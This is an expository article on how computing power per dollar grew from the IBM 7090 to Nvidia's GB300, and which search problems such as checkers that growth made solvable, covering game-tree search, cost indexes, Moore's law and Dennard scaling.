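# The growth of computing power since 1959 and the search problems it made solvable

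## Search problems and why they looked hopeless in 1959

A search problem is one that can be solved by trying possibilities. It has a set of candidate answers, a way to produce them one after another, and a test for whether an answer is right. Examples include opening a combination lock without the combination, finding the best move in a board game, recovering a secret key, factoring a large number, and proving a theorem by checking every case. Computers do this repetitive work well, but in most interesting problems the number of candidates grows far faster than the size of the problem.

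Checkers (draughts in Britain) is a convenient starting point for measuring computers' progress against such numbers. In July 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, in which he estimated that exploring every line of play would take 10^21 centuries. Researchers solved the game in 2007.

### A puzzle small enough to do by hand

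One small search problem is to place four chess queens on a four-by-four board so that no two share a row, a column or a diagonal. Each row must hold exactly one queen, so a candidate solution is a list of four column numbers, one per row. Each row offers four choices, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 candidates. Testing a candidate means checking whether any two queens attack each other.

Exhaustive search means checking every candidate or proving that the skipped ones don't need checking. Such proofs save a good deal of work when placing four queens on a 4×4 board, one per row, so that none attacks another. If the first queen is in column 1, the second can go only in column 3 or 4. If the second is in column 3, the two queens attack every square of row 3, so there is no need to look at row 4. If it is in column 4, the third queen must go in column 2, which leaves no safe square in row 4.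 So no solution starts in column 1 or, by mirror symmetry, in column 4. Starting in column 2 forces every later choice and gives the solution 2, 4, 1, 3. The only other solution is its mirror image, 3, 1, 4, 2.

Someone who ignores the symmetry but drops each arrangement at its first clash tries 60 placements instead of writing out all 256 full arrangements. Programmers call this "pruning".

The count of 256 follows a general rule. If a search offers b choices at each of d steps, it has b^d possible sequences. The number b is the branching factor, and where the choices vary from step to step people use an average. Each further step multiplies the total by b again, with results like these:

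| Choices per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,024 | about 10^6 | about 10^12 |
| 8 | 64 | about 10^9 | about 10^18 | about 10^36 |
| 30 | 900 | about 6 × 10^14 | about 3 × 10^29 | about 10^59 |

### Games

In a two-player game, an opponent makes half the choices. One move by one player is called a ply. The game tree branches at each ply and contains every possible sequence of moves. The state space contains every distinct position. It is usually much smaller than the game tree because players can reach the same position by different routes. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a cross in the centre, a nought in a corner and a cross on an edge leave the same board whichever cross came first. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible sequences of play but only 5,478 positions.

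In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated the number of possible games and positions in chess. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. The correct figure is about 3 × 10^106 years, more than 10^16 times as long, but the conclusion is the same. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that would list the correct move for every position. It would need about 10^43 entries, far fewer than the number of variations but still far too many to store.

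In a game, unlike the queens puzzle, finding one sequence that ends in a win is not enough, because the opponent can choose different moves. The searcher has to work backwards from the ends of the sequences, assuming at each ply that the player to move picks the best move for their own side. Shannon gave a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. With positions scored from White's side, Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move and expect +1. This procedure is called minimax because one side minimises the score while the other maximises it. It gives perfect play when it starts from the real ends of the game, where every score is a win, a loss or a draw, but nobody could search that far in chess or checkers.

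### Samuel's 10^21 centuries

Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of moves. If a machine could consider three choices per "millimicrosecond", now called a nanosecond, he wrote, the search would take 10^21 centuries. At that rate, 3 × 10^9 choices a second, it would take about 3.3 × 10^30 seconds, and a century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds.

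He did not say where the 10^40 came from. Games in his first series of tests averaged 68 moves, counting both sides, and a little under four choices per move gives 10^40 over that length. A later estimate puts the branching factor in checkers, the average number of choices per move, at 2.8, which gives only about 10^30. All figures of this kind are sensitive to the branching factor, and here a modest change in it changes the total by ten orders of magnitude.

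The assumed speed was hypothetical. Samuel's program ran on an IBM 704, which, according to his appendix, took 2.6 milliseconds to find all the legal moves in a position, 1.5 milliseconds to make one move and work out the resulting board, and at least 2.4 milliseconds to score it. At 1.5 milliseconds a move, the 704 could try fewer than 700 moves a second, so the hypothetical machine was about four and a half million times faster. The full exploration would have taken the 704 around 5 × 10^27 centuries.

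A "choice" in this estimate also takes a computer more than one operation. An operation is a single elementary step, such as Shannon's examples of adding the numbers in two memory boxes and storing the sum in a third, or comparing two numbers to decide which instruction comes next. Samuel timed one routine of sixteen instructions at 408 microseconds, or about 25 microseconds per instruction, which suggests that trying a single move took something like sixty operations. His imaginary machine would therefore have had to perform about 2 × 10^11 operations a second.

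Comparisons between computers of different decades usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. A checkers program mostly shifts and compares patterns of bits, so any conversion between FLOP/s and moves searched is rough.

A more serious objection to the 10^40 figure is that it counts paths, many of which lead to the same positions. Checkers has only about 10^20 positions, so Samuel's imaginary machine could have visited each of them once in about a thousand years if it had somewhere to record the results. That much storage was as far out of reach as the speed. The magnetic tape on which his program kept positions for later use held about 53,000 of them.

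Samuel gave his estimate in a list of reasons why checkers suited research on machine learning, not as a forecast. One of those reasons was that no known procedure could guarantee a win or a draw. Others took the number as a statement about computing in general. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in 1961, Marvin Minsky called all well-defined problems trivial "in one sense", since a blind search through every possibility must eventually find a solution if one exists. He then repeated the figures of 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess. He argued that even a parallel computer built from every particle in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search chess, and concluded that better hardware alone could not be expected to solve every problem.

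Minsky's example holds for chess but not for checkers. A galaxy contains far more than 10^40 particles, so his computer would finish the checkers search almost at once. Both searches were impossible in 1961, but the chess search was 80 orders of magnitude larger, and only it was beyond any conceivable machine.

### What Samuel's program did instead

Samuel usually limited the machine to about 30 seconds a move. On his timings, that was enough time to examine about 7,500 positions, or every line to a depth of about four ply with eight choices at each. The program normally looked at least three ply ahead and continued past that only if a capture had just happened or was about to happen, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little. Lines with captures could run to 20 ply, the limit set by the memory reserved for the look-ahead.

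The machine had no time to examine all the play that could follow, so the program scored the position at the end of each line with a weighted sum. The main term was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Other terms measured features such as control of the centre and freedom to move. The program then used minimax to carry the scores back to the current position and pick a move.

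Samuel mainly wanted the program to improve with practice, and he tried two methods. One was rote learning, in which the program stored positions it had met along with their scores. If a three-ply look-ahead ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program in effect looked six ply ahead while searching only three. This version learned to open well and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many stored positions, and he rated it a better-than-average novice.

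The other method adjusted the scoring. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with a new score based on further play and look-ahead, then changed the terms' weights to narrow the gap. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. After 28 games, people who played it described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it.

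Solving checkers requires a proof of the result under perfect play, which is far harder than writing a program that plays better than its author. Samuel's program made a good guess at each move, but the guess could be wrong, and strong players could beat it. In his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, had won all four games he played against the program by mail, though the program drew one hurried game across the board.

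### What could shrink the number

The time an exhaustive search takes is the number of candidates multiplied by the operations needed to check each one, divided by the combined operations per second of all the machines running it. Faster machines can make such a search feasible, as can paying for more machines or longer use of them, or finding a method that examines fewer candidates.

The sequel describes alpha-beta pruning, which reduces the number of moves a program has to examine without changing the answer. Suppose the program has already found a move that guarantees a score of +2 and is now looking at another. If the opponent has a reply that holds this other move to +1, the program can drop it, because the remaining replies could only lower that score. One good reply is enough to refute a bad move, so for much of the tree the search needs only one choice at every second ply. If the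 program always examines the best moves first, the effective branching factor falls to about the square root of the original.

Samuel calculated that looking ten ply ahead, with eight choices at each ply, would take about 66,000 evaluations and five minutes with ideal pruning. Without pruning, it would take about 10^9 evaluations and more than 1,000 hours. Real programs cannot identify the best move in advance, and his saved less than the ideal, but he found that pruning still easily cut the work a thousandfold or more in actual games.

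A perfect saving of this kind, applied to all of checkers, would reduce 10^40 to roughly 10^20. The machine Samuel imagined in 1959 would then need one or two thousand years. A thousand such machines would need a year or two if the work divided cleanly among them. His IBM 704 would still have needed billions of years.

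## Operations per second and per dollar, 1959 to 2026

Samuel's imaginary checkers machine would have had to perform about 2 × 10^11 operations a second. The IBM 7090, a large scientific computer first delivered in late 1959, did between 30,000 and 208,000, depending on the operation. One GB300, a chip that Nvidia has sold for AI work since 2025, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, or 1.5 × 10^16 with very short numbers. Per dollar of purchase price, after inflation, the GB300 can do between a trillion and nearly 200 trillion times as many operations a second as the 7090.

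That range is wide because people count operations and prices in different ways, but both ends imply similar growth rates. Over 65 years, the low figure means a doubling every 20 months and the high one every 17.

### Counting operations

The simplest measure of a computer's speed is the number of instructions it carries out per second, usually given in millions (MIPS). But instructions take different amounts of time, so the result depends on which ones the machine runs. According to IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), the 7090 could do 208,330 fixed-point additions a second (roughly, additions of whole numbers), 68,490 floating-point additions or 37,730 floating-point multiplications, a 5.5-fold difference between the fastest and slowest of the three.

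FLOP/s ratings count only floating-point operations. Chip makers today count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. On the IBM 7090, such a pair took 26.5 + 14.6 = 41.1 microseconds, or about 48,700 FLOP/s. Invention & Technology's *A Few Words About This Picture* gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000 FLOP/s and equates the 7090's speed with that of the IBM AT, a desktop computer of the 1980s.

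Programs do much besides arithmetic. For *Changes in Computer Performance* (1966), Kenneth Knight examined about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems run on an IBM 704 and a 7090. About 72% were branches, shifts, loads and other logical steps. Knight timed each computer on this mix, added the time it would sit idle waiting for tapes and card readers, and adjusted for the size of its memory. He based the memory adjustment on the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other experts, because no one could measure the value of memory directly. He rated the 7090 at 97,350 operations a second and the 704, the model Samuel used, at 10,670. Knight's mix probably suits a checkers program better than a count of multiplications does.

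A benchmark scores each machine by how long it takes to run the same set of programs, rather than by counting its operations. The best-known set for processors comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its 2000 edition included a chess program, a file compressor and a simulated car crash. Benchmarks are closer to real use than operation counts, but different benchmarks give different results. The economist William Nordhaus compared two of them on the same 30 personal computers, sold over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar rose 46% a year on one benchmark and 27% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference to him.

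No single benchmark covers the whole period, because a 1959 computer could not have run the modern ones. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) linked addition times for early calculators, Knight's formula for computers up to about 1975, and later benchmarks into one index. Its unit is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Errors could build up at each link, so he had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The Dell was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as the person in this test, close to the index's figure of 4.1 × 10^11.

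AI chips are also hard to compare because they can work on numbers 32, 16, 8 or even 4 binary digits (bits) wide, and they handle narrow numbers much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts them on one scale, bit-operations per second, by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the width of the numbers. On this scale, 4,000 four-bit operations count the same as 1,000 sixteen-bit ones. This weighting is reasonable for neural networks, which tolerate rough arithmetic, but a program that needs exact 32-bit results gains nothing from a faster four-bit unit.

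### Counting dollars

In 1960 a typical 7090 system sold for $2.9 million or rented for $63,500 a month, so buying one cost a little less than four years' rent. According to Strickland's *IBM Rental Practice*, the monthly charge covered one shift, or 176 hours, and customers paid extra for more time. An hour on the 7090 therefore cost about $361.

Knight's data give prices as seconds of computer time per dollar. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a later re-analysis, points out that Knight never said where those prices came from. His figure for the 7090 is 9.742 seconds per dollar. Spreading the list rent over one shift's hours gives 9.98 seconds per dollar, so he very likely used one-shift rents.

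Someone who bought a 7090 and ran it day and night, about 730 hours a month, got four times as much computing from it as a one-shift renter did, so a comparison between a rented old machine and a purchased new one can be off by a factor of four. Rental prices can also differ from purchase prices for reasons unrelated to hardware. In 2015, according to AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, computing rented over the internet cost around a hundred times as much as other forms. By late 2017 the rent for one large Amazon machine had fallen from $1.17 to $0.62 an hour.

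Inflation matters less. The 7090's price of $2.9 million equals about $24 million in 2025 dollars using the price index for the whole economy, or about $32 million using consumer prices.

The prices also cover different things. The 7090's price covered a whole computer, while Epoch AI's prices cover an accelerator chip on its card or module, without the server around it. Official statistics have the opposite problem, because they include much besides the processor. The US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 17% a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing fell by about 40% a year over nearly the same period. Over 35 years that difference compounds to a factor of about 70,000. One reason for the difference is that most of a computer's price now goes to parts other than the processor. Nordhaus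 cites a 2005 Dell that sold for $809 and contained a $218 processor, with the rest going to the disk drive, ports, software and case. The official index also tracked the prices of components and did not measure speed directly.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

IBM promised that the 7090 would be at least five times as fast as its predecessor, the 709. The European physics laboratory CERN ran both machines and found the 7090 about four times as powerful, according to CERN's *Just add "0"*.

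Modern chip ratings are theoretical peaks calculated from the specification. To reach them, a chip must apply the same calculation to many numbers at once and receive those numbers from memory on time. Epoch AI warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially from the rating, depending on the software, the memory and the connections between chips. Neural networks run well on these chips because they consist largely of this kind of arithmetic. Game-playing searches that branch at every move run poorly on them, so measurements on ordinary processors are a better guide to how much faster those searches became.

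The fastest machine is usually not the cheapest per operation. Nordhaus calculated that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell personal computer. Between June 1993 and November 2006, the top speed on the TOP500 list of supercomputers rose from 59.7 billion to 280,600 billion FLOP/s, or 87% a year. Part of that rise came from building bigger machines. The 2006 leader, another IBM supercomputer called Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors.

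### The IBM 7090 against the Nvidia GB300

According to Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on the GB300 at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Nvidia rates one GB300 graphics processor at about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s on four-bit numbers, or 6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. Together, these figures imply a price of around $42,000 per processor. Nvidia rates the same processor at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, the nearest match to the 7090's 36-bit words.

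The comparison below uses a speed of 48,700 FLOP/s and a cost of $24 million for the 7090, and a gap of 65.5 years between it and the GB300. Multiplying the 7090's speed by its 36 bits gives 1.75 × 10^6 bit-operations per second. The GB300 costs about 1/570 as much as the 7090, so each speed ratio is multiplied by about 570 when measured per dollar.

| Measure | IBM 7090 | Nvidia GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar |
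|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s on 32- or 36-bit numbers | 48,700 | 8 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^11 | 20 months |
| Bit-operations per second | 1.75 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^13 | 18 months |
| FLOP/s at any width | 48,700 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^11 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 17 months |

The doubling time is the number of years divided by the number of doublings in the gain. The gain in bit-operations, a factor of 2 × 10^13, is about 44 doublings over 65.5 years, or one every year and a half.

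The bottom row overstates the GB300's advantage because it counts a four-bit operation as equal to a 36-bit one. The top row is the fairest comparison for general calculation, and the middle row is the fairest for neural networks.

Other adjustments change the doubling time by less than a month. If the server, networking and installation double the price of the GB300, the gain per dollar halves. That removes one of the 44 doublings and lengthens the doubling time by less than two weeks. If the chip reaches only a third of its peak speed, the doubling time rises by about three weeks. Charging the 7090 at its one-shift rent and spreading the GB300's price over the same four years of continuous use together shorten the doubling time by a little under a month.

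Over short periods, the choice of machines and speed measures greatly affects the estimated growth rate. Control Data's 6600, which appeared in September 1964, cost about as much as the 7090 in 2025 dollars and reached up to three million FLOP/s. Comparing that peak speed with the 7090's average speed gives an apparent sixtyfold gain in less than five years, or a doubling every ten months. The two measures differ and the 6600 was an exceptional computer, so a growth rate for a single decade should be based on many machines.

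### The record, 1944 to 2022

Knight collected 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and a second article added 63 from 1963 to 1967. Big machines delivered more operations per dollar than small ones, so he could not simply compare that figure from year to year. Under Grosch's law, a rule of the time, computing power rose with the square of cost, so twice the rent bought four times the speed. Knight therefore fitted a curve of power against cost for each year and measured how far the curve moved. Between 1950 and 1962, operations per dollar rose 81% a year for scientific work and 87% for commercial work.

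Those rates are somewhat uncertain. The Shape of Code refitted Knight's curves by computer and found that, for commercial computing, power rose with cost raised to an exponent of 2.38, close to Knight's 2.18. For scientific computing, it found an exponent of 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92. Either Knight used numbers other than those he printed, or one of the two analyses contains a large mistake. A comparison of two machines in Knight's table suggests slower growth. The 704 gave 141,000 scientific operations per rental dollar, and the 7090, about four years newer, gave about 950,000, an increase of about 60% a year.

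Nordhaus compiled data on 253 computing devices, some from the nineteenth century, and found that by 2006 computing had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion. The lower figure reflects speed alone, while the higher one compares the cost of computing with the cost of labour and so also includes the rise in wages. Almost all of the gain came after about 1944. The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk.

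Computing per dollar grew quickly but unevenly after World War II. The slowest decade was 1975 to 1985, when it grew about 24% a year. In the next decade it more than doubled every year. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Compounding his growth rates from 1959 to 2006 gives a roughly six-billion-fold increase in computing per dollar.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four earlier compilations, including an older version of Nordhaus's. It concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years, but FLOP/s per dollar only every 7.7 years. The compilations agreed fairly well, but two of them used the same data, gathered by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

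Two years later, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked only at recent hardware and found much slower growth. It concentrated on graphics chips (GPUs), which had become the cheapest source of arithmetic. Their peak 32-bit speed per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and scores from a separate benchmark were growing tenfold every 12. The researchers acknowledged that their data combined different benchmarks, uncertain release prices and figures from Wikipedia, and that they had caught errors mainly when a result looked unbelievable. They warned that any remaining errors would tend to be ones that made the results look plausible.

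Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPU prices covered 470 models released since 2006 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is slower than the 1990s trend but faster than the 2017 estimate.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) asked whether progress had slowed. They extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using SPEC scores for general-purpose processors (CPUs) and Epoch AI's data for GPUs, and allowed the growth rate to change in 2005 and 2015. Growth in computing per dollar slowed for both kinds of chip. For CPUs, it averaged only 3% a year across four benchmarks after 2015. For GPUs, it fell from 39% a year to 21%.

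The table gives results as ordinary annual growth in computing per dollar. The sources use three different conventions, which makes some of their results look further apart than they are. Nordhaus reports growth in natural logarithms, so his 60.8% a year for 1995 to 2006 equals ordinary growth of 84%. Coyle and Hampton use base-ten logarithms, so their 19.5% for 2000 to 2005 equals 57%. The growth rate therefore fell by about a third between the two estimates, although the printed figures differ by two-thirds.

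| Period | Source | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–62 | Knight | Rented computers, scientific work | 81% | 1.2 years |
| 1955–65 | Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 110% | 0.9 years |
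| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds | 84% | 1.1 years |
| About 1990–2015 | AI Impacts | Mixed | 78% | 1.2 years |
| 2000–05 | Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–15 | Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–22 | Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 3% | over 20 years |
| 2006–15 | Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2011–17 | AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs | 15–26% | 3 to 5 years |
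| 2015–22 | Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 years |
| 2023–25 | Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different years. A trend that starts around 1990 includes the fastest years on record, which a trend that starts in 2011 misses. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of hardware and test.

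Knight's 81% and Nordhaus's 53% for the 1950s differ partly because they treated machine size differently. Knight compared machines of equal cost, while Nordhaus fitted one trend to large and small machines together. If small computers delivered less computing per dollar, as Grosch's law implies, and became more common, they would have lowered Nordhaus's figure. Inflation explains little of the gap, since prices rose slowly in those years.

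For recent CPUs, the measured growth in computing per dollar depends on whether the test runs one task or many. SPEC publishes "speed" scores, which measure how quickly a machine finishes a single task, and "rate" scores, which measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Since about 2005, CPUs have gained mostly by adding cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. More cores raise the rate score, but a single task may not be able to use them. Coyle and Hampton found that after 2015, computing per dollar on whole-number programs rose 12% a year by the rate score and 6% by the speed score, though the 6% figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On floating-point programs, computing per dollar fell about 13% a year by the speed score, perhaps because demand from AI and other heavy users pushed prices up. Chip shortages during the pandemic may have made this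 worse, though the slowdown began earlier.

A search that divides cleanly among many cores runs faster on a machine with a higher rate score. If each step depends on the last, only a higher speed score helps.

Whether computing as a whole slowed down after 2015 depends on how much of it people did on GPUs. Nobody had good figures for that, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 1% of use in 2006 and rose to about 5% by 2022, combined growth after 2015 was only 4% a year. If they rose to half of all use, growth was 21% a year. A middle case, with GPU shares taken from the TOP500 supercomputers, gave 15%.

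As a rough check on the whole record, multiplying Nordhaus's growth rates to 2006, the GPU rates to 2022 and Epoch AI's gain from 2023 to 2025 gives a total gain per dollar of about 10^12. The top row of the 7090 comparison, which uses none of those rates, gives 9 × 10^11. The data are too rough to expect such a close match. The multiplication leaves out the jump in operations per dollar when buyers moved from CPUs to GPUs, and the 2023 to 2025 gain is measured in bit-operations, while the earlier rates use 32-bit arithmetic or benchmark scores. Still, a trillionfold gain per dollar since 1959 is a sound estimate for general arithmetic, to within an order of magnitude.

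### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI's current series divides the total peak bit-operations per second of all the AI chips sold each quarter, across 24 models, by their total cost in 2025 dollars. Models that sold more therefore count for more. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

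Growth was very uneven. Until the middle of 2024, most spending went to one product line, Nvidia's H100 and H200, and average performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year. In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, the GB200 gave 1.7 to 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. By the last quarter of 2025, these two accounted for nearly four-fifths of spending, and the average had been roughly doubling each year. Because the data cover so few product generations, the 49% figure depends on where the series starts and stops. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year.

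A longer comparison lends this rate some support. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is again about 49% a year.

This rate applies to the arithmetic that neural networks use. Nvidia rated the P100 at around 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so on that measure the GB300 is only about eight times as fast for 5.5 times the price. Speed per dollar therefore rose by less than half in nine years. Most of Nvidia's improvements were to arithmetic with fewer bits, so programs that need full 32-bit precision gained little. This also explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's 49% and the 21% that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs, since they measured 32-bit speed. They argued that this choice hardly affected the trend,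 but their data ended in 2022, before Nvidia's Blackwell chips introduced four-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still gives 49% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years. The sales data stop at the end of 2025 because estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so these figures do not reflect prices paid in 2026.

Google and Amazon chips offer better value than Nvidia's in the series. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Much of that advantage arises because Epoch AI prices each chip at what its main owner paid. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's large profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only the cost of production plus a manufacturing partner's smaller margin.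 Someone renting a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which the series leaves out. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and once those sales enter the data, readers will be able to compare Google's and Nvidia's chips at market prices.

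## What made computation faster and cheaper

Nvidia's GB300 has 20,480 arithmetic units for 32-bit numbers. Each can finish a multiplication and an addition about every half nanosecond, roughly 80,000 times as often as the IBM 7090 could. Multiplying 80,000 by 20,480 gives the 1.6-billionfold difference in speed between the two machines, and the GB300's lower price accounts for the rest of the gain per dollar.

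Smaller transistors were the main reason units became faster, more numerous and cheaper. Since about 2005, however, shrinking transistors has done little to speed up a single unit. Most later growth came from running more units at once, designing circuits for one task and using numbers with fewer bits. These methods help some searches far more than others.

### Smaller transistors

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and computer logic consists of such switches wired together. The 7090 used individually packaged transistors where the 709 had used vacuum tubes. Logic built this way needed about a tenth as much power as tube logic, according to *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009).

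An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers print the pattern photographically, so a chip's cost depends mostly on its area and the number of printing steps. If the components shrink, the same area holds more of them at nearly the same cost.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described the economics of integrated circuits in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965). Adding components to a simple circuit lowered the cost per component because they shared one package. Past a certain size, defects spoiled so many chips that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore wrote that this number had been doubling every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. His trend line ran through only five points, from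 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. Nvidia's current Blackwell processors contain 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. Going from 50 components to 208 billion takes 32 doublings, or one every 22 or 23 months over 60 years. This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because Moore was counting components on the cheapest chip and Blackwell is among the most expensive.

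Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. In the popular version, performance doubles every 18 months. Moore never said this, as Koomey and colleagues point out, but it fits personal computers from 1981 to 2009 quite well.

### Why smaller transistors ran faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, S. The charge needed to switch the transistor falls by a factor of S², but the current that carries it falls by only S, so switching takes 1/S as long. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge held per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of S³. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame give the same rules, and a typical generation of chips had an S of about 1.4.

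| Quantity | Change | With S = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, voltage, current, capacitance | 1/S | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | S² | 2 |
| Switching speed | S | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 1/S³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/S² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, while producing the same heat. Without this scaling, denser chips would soon have overheated, which helps explain the title of The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

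Clock speeds rose faster than Dennard's scaling rules predict. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974 had features 6 micrometres wide and ran at 2 million cycles a second. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had 90-nanometre features and ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. Features shrank 67-fold, which under the rules would make the clock 67 times faster, but it became 1,900 times faster. Designers got the remaining factor of 28 partly by dividing each instruction into shorter steps and partly by keeping voltages higher than the rules prescribe, which made the chips hotter.

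Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts cut from the voltage at which the transistor switches on. That rate depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, so making transistors smaller does not improve it. The University of Cambridge course notes *Deep Submicron and Dark Silicon* put the lowest practical supply voltage at about one volt.

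If the voltage stays fixed and everything else follows the rules, the power per unit area doubles in each generation. Chip makers therefore held clock speeds down. Twenty years after the Pentium 4, the fastest desktop processors peaked at a little over 6 billion cycles a second, about 60% more than the Pentium 4. Even at a fixed clock speed, the power per unit area rises by about 40% per generation, so some of a modern chip has to sit idle at any moment.

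### More processors

Transistors continued to shrink after 2005, and manufacturers used the extra room to put more cores on each chip. Graphics chips (GPUs) do far more calculations at once. Every pixel in an image needs much the same calculation, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units and relatively little of the circuitry that helps a CPU core run one complicated task quickly.

A search whose cases are independent can be divided almost perfectly among processors. If a thousand cores are trying every combination of a lock, each can take a thousandth of the combinations, and they need to communicate only when one of them finds the answer. GPUs suit such searches if every case follows the same steps. Nvidia's chips run calculations in groups of 32 that share one stream of instructions. If half the group branches one way and half the other, the chip runs the two branches in turn,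 and half the units are idle during each. This is one reason game searches run badly on GPUs.

Game searches are also hard to divide among cores. Alpha-beta pruning uses the score of one move to skip most replies to the next. If two cores start on both moves at the same time, the second core lacks that score and examines positions that a single core would have skipped. Two cores are still faster than one, but less than twice as fast.

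The part of a program that cannot be divided among cores limits how much adding cores can speed it up, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If 5% of the running time on one core goes to steps that must run one after another, no number of cores can make the program more than 20 times as fast.

In some calculations every step needs the result of the one before, so extra cores do not help. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that required about 80 trillion successive squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, finished it in 2019 after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary computer. A rival team finished weeks later but needed only two months of computing, because it had configured a chip to do only the squaring.

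### Circuits for one job and shorter numbers

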